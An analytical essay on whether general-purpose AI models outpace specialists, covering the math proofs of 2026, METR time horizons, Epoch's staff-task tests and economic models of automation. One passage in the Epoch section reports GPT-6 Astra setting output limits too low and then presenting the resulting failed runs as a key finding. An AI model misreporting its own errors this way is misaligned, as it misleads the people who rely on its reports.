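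Dividing up the work also creates new ways to fail. If a job passes through ten agents in turn and each does its part correctly 95 per cent of the time, the whole job is done correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, unless something catches the mistakes. The agent in charge also has to understand the job. If it can't read a balance sheet, it won't notice that another agent has sent last year's accounts. Anyone who wants a patchwork to handle unfamiliar jobs will therefore probably put a general-purpose model in charge.

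The most impressive feat of coordination so far used general-purpose agents rather than specialists. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once, all running the same internal model, and that they sent each other 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's staff did part of the coordinating by asking some groups to prove the statement and others to disprove it. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Working together gave the groups speed and a variety of approaches, but each agent already had the model's full range of abilities.

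### One model trained on many tasks

A developer trains a model by showing it examples and slightly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. When several tasks use the same parameters, training on one task can improve performance on another. This is called positive transfer. For example, a model that learns to follow a long argument in a chemistry textbook may use some of the same parameters to follow one in a contract.

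Dhar and colleagues support training on many tasks with a theorem. A model usually does better on the examples it trained on than on new ones, and the theorem limits this gap. For a single task, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. If *n* related tasks share a model and each has the same number of examples, the limit shrinks by a further factor of about √*n*, so with 25 tasks it is about a fifth as large.

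The theorem limits only the gap, though. It doesn't guarantee that one model can do well on the training examples for every task. Suppose a cook uses one oven temperature for pizza, which needs 250 degrees, and meringues, which need 100. The cook turns the dial up when the pizza is pale and down when the meringues burn, eventually settling on about 175, which ruins both. Similarly, in negative transfer, tasks require conflicting changes to the same parameters, and the model does worse at each task than a specialist would.

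Larger models have more parameters to divide among tasks, which can reduce conflicts between them. Many developers also use routing. Some layers of a routed model contain many small networks, called experts, and another small network, the router, which sends each word to only one or a few of them. Training on words that need different treatment can then adjust different parameters. The model can also grow without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it, because most experts are inactive for any given word.

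Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as an acknowledgement that even "general" models work best when they specialise internally. They are partly right, but the router and the experts are trained together on all the tasks, and every word also passes through layers that all the tasks share. The experts also needn't specialise in recognisable subjects. When the French company Mistral checked which experts its Mixtral model used for different kinds of text, it found no obvious division by topic. A routed model is much more like one brain with specialised regions than a group of separate specialists.

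### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to outperform generalists because resources are limited. They cite ecologists who argue that an organism suited to many environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them. Competition similarly pushes firms to specialise. An AI system that divides its parameters and computing among unrelated tasks has less for each, so a system that concentrates on one task should do it better. Their main example is AlphaFold, whose developers chose its design and data for proteins alone. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match AlphaFold on proteins, unless it contained a specialist for proteins.

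The strength of this argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of 50 tasks takes 10 units of training, and 8 of those units teach skills that every task needs, such as understanding a request. Fifty specialists take 500 units, but one shared model takes only 8 + (50 × 2) = 108. If the tasks have nothing in common, both approaches take 500. Someone who needs only one of the tasks is still better off training a specialist, which takes 10 units. Proteins and laundry probably share very little, so they support the argument well, whereas drafting a contract and drafting a letter of complaint share a lot.

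A general-purpose model also doesn't have to match AlphaFold unaided, because it can run AlphaFold when somebody asks about a protein. Biologists do the same, and people don't consider them less generally intelligent for it.

Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that keeps acquiring new specialities. They propose a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to learn to outperform people at any task, and would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI as impossible to assess, because testing a system on most economically valuable work would require an ever-growing set of tests.

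How quickly a system seems to learn depends on whether we measure time or practice. AlphaZero overtook a leading chess engine in four hours, but it practised far more in that time than any person could. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency as well as speed, but don't explain how to compare a fast learner that uses thousands of chips with a slow one that uses a laptop. Their definition also has the fault they find in OpenAI's. Timing a system on ten new tasks wouldn't show that it can learn *any* task people can do, so showing that a system meets their definition would also take an ever-growing set of tests.

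A system that met the definition in *AI Must Embrace Specialization* would have to be a very general learner, even if everything it learned was a speciality. On this point the paper is closer to Drexler and Chollet than its title suggests.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, drew a different conclusion from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a task into their programs, which helped for a while. But in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, these programs eventually lost to ones that relied on the general methods of search and learning. Those methods could use far more computing as it became cheaper, while researchers' knowledge couldn't grow nearly as fast.

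Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but say it applies to building knowledge of a subject into a program, not to having the program specialise in that subject. They argue that as computers improve, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaZero fits both views, since its developers used one general method to train a separate copy for each game.

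This reply is sound if the specialist and the generalist have equal resources, which they rarely do. A company that can sell one model to lawyers, programmers and schools can afford to spend far more on training it than a company that sells only to lawyers. The general model may therefore be better at law even if each dollar spent on training it improves its legal ability less.

### Contests in programming and mathematics

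OpenAI compared the two approaches in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It had given a model called o1-ioi extra training in programming, designed a strategy for it by hand, and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The system divided each problem into parts, wrote 10,000 programs for each part, grouped the programs that behaved alike on test inputs, and used a scoring rule to choose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

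A later model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with the usual 50 submissions and no hand-designed strategy. It had learned some of what the developers of o1-ioi had programmed, such as writing a slow, simple program to check the answers of a fast one. This is what Sutton would expect. But o3 also had more general training than o1-ioi, so the result can't show that a specialist with the same training would have scored lower.

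The Decoder's *Alibaba's new math-optimized AI models Qwen2-Math school other top LLMs* reports that in 2024 Qwen2-Math, a specialised model, beat GPT-4 and other leading general models on mathematics benchmarks. Alibaba built Qwen2-Math from a general language model, which it trained further on mathematical books, code and exam questions.

That summer Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved four of the six problems, one of them after three days, and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

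A year later an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35, enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, it worked in ordinary language, without tools, and had the same two four-and-a-half-hour sessions as the students. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, calling it "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system".

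Jackson also reports complaints that OpenAI had used its own graders and not the olympiad's official marking guidelines. But Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, another general-purpose model, got the same score that summer from the olympiad's own graders. DeepMind had prepared it specifically for the olympiad with a collection of good solutions and some tips for the problems. The problems also differed between the two years. Even so, the general models were much faster than the specialists of 2024 and didn't need anyone to translate the problems.

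### How the proofs of 2026 came about

General-purpose models then moved on to problems that no person had solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question that Paul Erdős had asked 80 years earlier, about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem.

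In August an internal version of Astra produced ten more major results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* puts the computing cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. OpenAI released Astra to the public a few weeks later, so in this case outsiders could see that the model that did the mathematics also wrote code and played ARC Prize's games.

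A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the school method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* means eight times the work. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. In October an OpenAI model found that the exponent can be brought arbitrarily close to 2.25, which means about 4.8 times the work when *n* doubles. In November an OpenAI model produced a proof that no method can do better. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the argument, which starts from networks that check lists for repeated entries and uses a supposed faster way of multiplying matrices to compress many of these networks into one. The compressed network would be too small for the job, which would rule out the faster method. OpenAI's Lean check covers only methods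 that don't use division, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), while the paper's full claim also covers methods that do.

People did very little of the work of finding the October result. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt. The prompt, which Mowshowitz quotes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), told the model to solve the problem in full even if it was "open". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) identifies the model as the Navier–Stokes model. According to The Deep View, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had been training that system for "general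 purpose intelligence".

People also had to find out what the model's papers contained. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, read the November paper and noticed that one of its intermediate steps would be a major result on its own. If the step is right, circuits that check a list for repeats must grow faster than the list. Researchers had been stuck on problems of this kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the result, and specialists still have to confirm it.

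**3SUM and shortest paths.** The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The shortest-paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers and *n*³ steps for a network of *n* points. Computer scientists had long assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent alone would save about 1 per cent of the steps, but the method has enormous overheads, so the importance of the result is theoretical.

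Anthropic's Claude found an algorithm that computes chosen entries in the product of two long, thin matrices without computing the whole product. It builds on a method published in 1982, which repeatedly breaks a multiplication into smaller ones, and skips the branches that don't contribute to any chosen entry. Researchers had already proved that a fast way of doing this would speed up 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems, but they had mostly taken those proofs as evidence that no fast way existed. This very specialised algorithm led to faster solutions for many problems at once because people had spent decades working out what the problems had in common.

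The two human authors, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had tried similar ideas without success. After Claude found the algorithm, they simplified and strengthened it, worked out further consequences and wrote an explanation for people outside the field. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), soon followed.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** The zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which this formula equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that he worked with an internal version of Claude, and that two groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof the next day.

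An expert guided the AI much more here than in OpenAI's October release. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he thought of combining two approaches that had worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". A few months earlier, Claude had attempted the hypothesis without such guidance. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked it to try and then mostly sent it encouragement. Its first 650 ideas failed. About 60 copies of Claude then worked for a day and a half and proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6 per cent. Alpöge's guidance probably helped to turn partial progress into a proof, but he also had a later model and could build on OpenAI's October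 results, so we can't tell how much his guidance helped.

The finished proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which is a problem for another argument that Goldfeder and colleagues make against language models. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which becomes tiny as *n* grows. With a one-in-a-million chance of error on each line, a proof of that length would be free of errors about once in 24 million attempts. But the formula applies only if nobody corrects mistakes along the way, and Lean rejects faulty steps, so the writer can repair them. The argument has more force for work without such a checker, such as retirement planning.

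Lean, a narrow system, did work that these general-purpose models couldn't yet do as reliably. A narrow approach to discovery also had some success. Forkast News reports that in September Anima Anandkumar's team at Caltech released a solution to the problem of fluids without viscosity, and that the team used a neural network designed around the physics, not a language model.

### What is wearing down the human advantage

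Narrow systems overtook people at chess and Go, and are now taking over some of the driving. In programming and mathematics, general-purpose models have caused most of the decline in the human advantage since 2025. A narrow system wins at a task that somebody chose and often spent years on, so Kasparov's defeat at chess gave accountants little evidence about their own work. A general-purpose model's win is better evidence of what it could do next, because the same model can be tried on other tasks. OpenAI's October model attempted 4,000 problems in many branches of mathematics, and nobody had to build a new system for any of them.

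It is unclear how much that evidence shows about general intelligence. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can score every attempt at a formal proof, just as it can score a game of chess. Developers can therefore reward a model for millions of correct proofs, but they can't train it to plan weddings in this way.

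A general-purpose model might even be a patchwork of many skills that its developers paid to train one at a time, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. Astra provides some evidence against this, because it learned to play ARC Prize's unfamiliar games and can also prove theorems. But those games have clear rules and a definite way to win, so success at them is also little evidence of how well a model would handle a wedding.

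General-purpose models can also reduce the human advantage by producing narrow systems. A small firm would never have paid programmers to automate its invoice sorting, so a clerk did it. Now the owner can have a model write the program in an afternoon. The program is as narrow as Deep Blue, but it exists only because a general system made it cheap enough to write.

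## What people still do better and how much it matters

A computer can't automatically score a wedding plan or much of the work people do in offices, so Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

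The test grew out of one that Epoch ran in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would look for if an employee handed in the work, and a model's score is the share of those items it satisfies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that only a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65 per cent. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

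A model that scores 65 per cent hasn't necessarily done 65 per cent of the job, because it may have satisfied the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That error would have misled anyone who believed it, even if the code and charts were good.

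The November models had similar problems with research. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which makes it hard for them to improve a draft without a person's help.

Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed any of them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, people will always be better at the ones that remain. The rise in the best score from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month is therefore more informative than the list of failures, provided the two rounds are comparable.

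### The length of task an AI can complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, compares them with people by the length of the tasks the models can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in 50 per cent of attempts. METR times experts on a set of mostly software tasks and runs the model on the same set. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

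Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. This surprised even specialists. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that the software engineering forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative" about a month later.

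The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR's range of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that it could not do. Of the 228 tasks, 31 were eight hours or longer, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of human time, so this effect doesn't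 explain the growth in time horizons since o1.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer can score every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. A programmer at a bank has to agree on changes with colleagues and may not get a second chance if an update stops people's cards working.

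METR has responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

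### AI agents at work in AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish its researchers' actual tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

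The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that people still have to supervise the agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

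In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's charts overstate what AI can do. He uses a stricter standard, the length of task at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. He calculates that this is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives a length 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

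Part of that gap comes from how METR timed people. It used generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. A job that METR would time at three hours might then take an OpenAI researcher 18 minutes. If the full factor of ten applies, a large gap of three- or fourfold remains. Naam is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a day and a half. But OpenAI's own figures show that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks more than doubled in seven months.

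### Freelance projects, office tasks and robots

In 2025, two tests of AI on paid work gave very different impressions of its ability. For GDPval, OpenAI drew tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing management and accountancy, and asked experienced professionals to compare AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, the Remote Labor Index tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, including game development and product design. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects.

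GDPval and the Remote Labor Index tested different kinds of work, and their tasks also differed in size. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the files needed to do it, while a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index can fail because one of its many parts is missing or doesn't open. The GDPval result was therefore more relevant to someone who needed a memo, and the Remote Labor Index to someone who needed a finished game. Both results are now too old to be a guide to current models.

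OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This compares two models, so it doesn't show whether the newer one is better than professionals in those fields.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing subjects by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. That choice makes sense for deciding where to use an expensive model, but it would be a poor way to find out what people still do better, because it excludes work that AI may be slow to change.

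The tests above leave out nearly all physical work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, but only for intellectual tasks on a computer. He excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

Machines are improving at physical tasks too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as reporting that the model also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. It got real robots to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, among other tasks, and did some tasks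 it had not been explicitly trained to do.

This is good evidence against assuming that people will always be better at physical work. But a simulated robot can drop things repeatedly without hurting anyone, while a care worker helping a frightened man out of the bath has to judge how much weight he can take and get it right every time. None of these results comes close to testing that.

### How fast the gaps are closing

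| Work | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's staff tasks, best model | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Simulated robot, Claude Fable | 27.6% (version 5.1) | 64.9% (version 5.2) |

We can't predict when these lines will reach 100 per cent by extending them. The remaining failures may be harder than those that models have already overcome, and a 65 per cent success rate doesn't mean that a robot is two-thirds of the way to being safe in a kitchen. There is less evidence on research judgement. METR's results for designing evaluations come from a single round, so they show a gap in November 2026 but not how fast it is closing.

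### Why a small gap can hold up a lot of work

If a project takes 100 hours and machines learn to do 90 of them almost instantly, it still takes about 10 hours. Making the machines even faster would barely help, so any further speedup has to come from the 10 hours that people still do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this possibility in AI research, where tasks that are hard to automate could limit progress as they take up more of researchers' time. A shortage of computing power could also limit progress.

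How much a gap matters depends on whether machine work can make up for missing human work. Economists often combine machine and human work with a formula like the adjustable average that Fourati used for test scores. Let A be the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work, weighted equally.

- If the two are complements, meaning that each needs the other, one version is the harmonic mean: output = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/H).
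- If one can easily replace the other, output might be (½√A + ½√H)². Economists say that this version has an elasticity of substitution of 2, while the harmonic mean has an elasticity of ½.

| A | H | Output, complements | Output, easy substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 266 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3.99 | 273 |

If machine work complements human work, a hundredfold increase in machine work raises output by only about 10 per cent, but doubling the human work after that almost doubles output. If machine work can easily replace human work, the same increase raises output about sixtyfold, and doubling the human work then adds very little.

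Real jobs contain both kinds of work. A firm that translates product manuals can use machines for more of the translating and people for less, so the two are substitutes. But if a surgeon has to approve every treatment plan, the surgeon's time limits how many patients can be treated, even if a machine writes a thousand plans an hour.

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model how automation affects pay. They multiply the quality of every task to get the quality of the product, so one badly done task spoils the rest, just as the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, workers have more time to do the others well, and good work on those tasks becomes worth more. Workers' income can therefore rise while machines take over part of their job.

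The protection lasts only until machines can do the human part, and a valuable bottleneck is attractive to automate. In the example with complements, a thousand units of machine work and one of human work produce an output of 2. If machines also did a thousand units of the human part, output would jump to 1,000. Automation could therefore have modest effects for years and then a very large one when machines learn the last task. During those years, someone might wrongly conclude from the modest effects that the machines weren't improving.

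### Work that machines do better but people keep

People can also keep a job when a machine does it better, if the machine has something more valuable to do. Economists call this comparative advantage. The numbers here are invented:

| Output in one hour | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts checked | 100 | 1 |
| Letters translated | 10 | 2 |

Suppose a machine is better than a person at both translating letters and checking contracts. A firm has one hour of machine time and five hours of a person's time, and it needs ten letters translated. The letters would take either the machine's whole hour or all five of the person's hours. The firm should give them to the person, because the machine can check 100 contracts in its hour, while the person can check only five in five hours.

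The argument depends on machine time being scarce, and it doesn't guarantee good pay. In an hour, a person translates two letters that the machine could translate in 12 minutes. If machine time costs $100 an hour, the machine's translation costs $20, so the firm won't pay a person more than $20 an hour. If machine time falls to $25 an hour, the limit falls to $5. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, machine time would drop from $100 to about $1.56 an hour in three years, and the translator could charge at most 31 cents an hour.

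The person would still have a comparative advantage in translation, but couldn't live on it.

Pascual Restrepo draws a similar conclusion about a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computing can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Machines then take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some of the less essential work, but their wages approach the cost of the computing needed to replace them, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. Wages need not fall along with that share, since total income could grow enormously.

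In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can keep rising if there are always more complex tasks that machines haven't yet mastered, but collapse if machines master them all. Gans and Goldfarb's hopeful result is about partial automation and Restrepo's gloomy one is about complete automation, so the two are compatible.

The limit doesn't apply to some work because the customer wants a person to do it. People pay to watch Magnus Carlsen even though a phone plays better chess, and a grieving family may not want a machine to lead the funeral. The limit also doesn't apply where the law requires a human decision.

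Computing costs still make people cheaper than AI agents for some work. METR has estimated the "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending above which a person becomes cheaper than an agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best agent was cheaper than a person only for small improvements.

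METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better. But price affects who does the work. Kan and colleagues say that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. In October, the typical OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which would pay for 16 hours of human work at METR's rate. Few employers would spend that much on someone who answers customers' emails. But prices are falling quickly. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

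### Whether people and AI do better together

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This result comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023.

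Adding the AI tended to help where people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse where the AI was better. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

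A second opinion can do harm. Suppose an AI gets 90 cases in 100 right. A person who checks its answers corrects six of the ten mistakes but also overrules eight right answers, so the total falls to 88. If the same person overruled only two right answers, the total would rise to 94. The result depends on how well people can tell when the AI is wrong, which is often difficult for someone who knows less than the AI.

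A later experiment with a language model fits the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult cases to 50 doctors. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, perhaps because they had no training in using it or didn't trust answers that disagreed with theirs. The cases were written summaries, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could have examined a patient or noticed what the patient left out.

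The evidence on programmers has changed as the tools have improved. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers working on projects they knew well took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to newer data on how AI accelerates software developers. By then METR had trouble running the experiment because many programmers didn't want to submit tasks they might have to do without AI, so it probably missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most.

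In an internal OpenAI poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. This suggests that they value two years of AI progress more than a human colleague. But the poll reflects the preferences of people who build the product and doesn't measure how much work they get done.

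People still supply most of the ideas, but AI now contributes to some of them. Researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. Two months later, some researchers doing the same work on GPT-6.2 Astra described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher came up with the main idea for a method, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

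Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Jones that he expects people and AI together to outperform either alone at first, and AI alone to become more efficient later, as happened in chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against a field that included grandmasters with computers, because they were good at deciding which program to trust and when. Chess engines are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. The same could happen in research if models learn to judge which ideas and results are good. For now, a researcher can still improve the models' work by catching mistakes, such as treating a badly chosen setting as a discovery.
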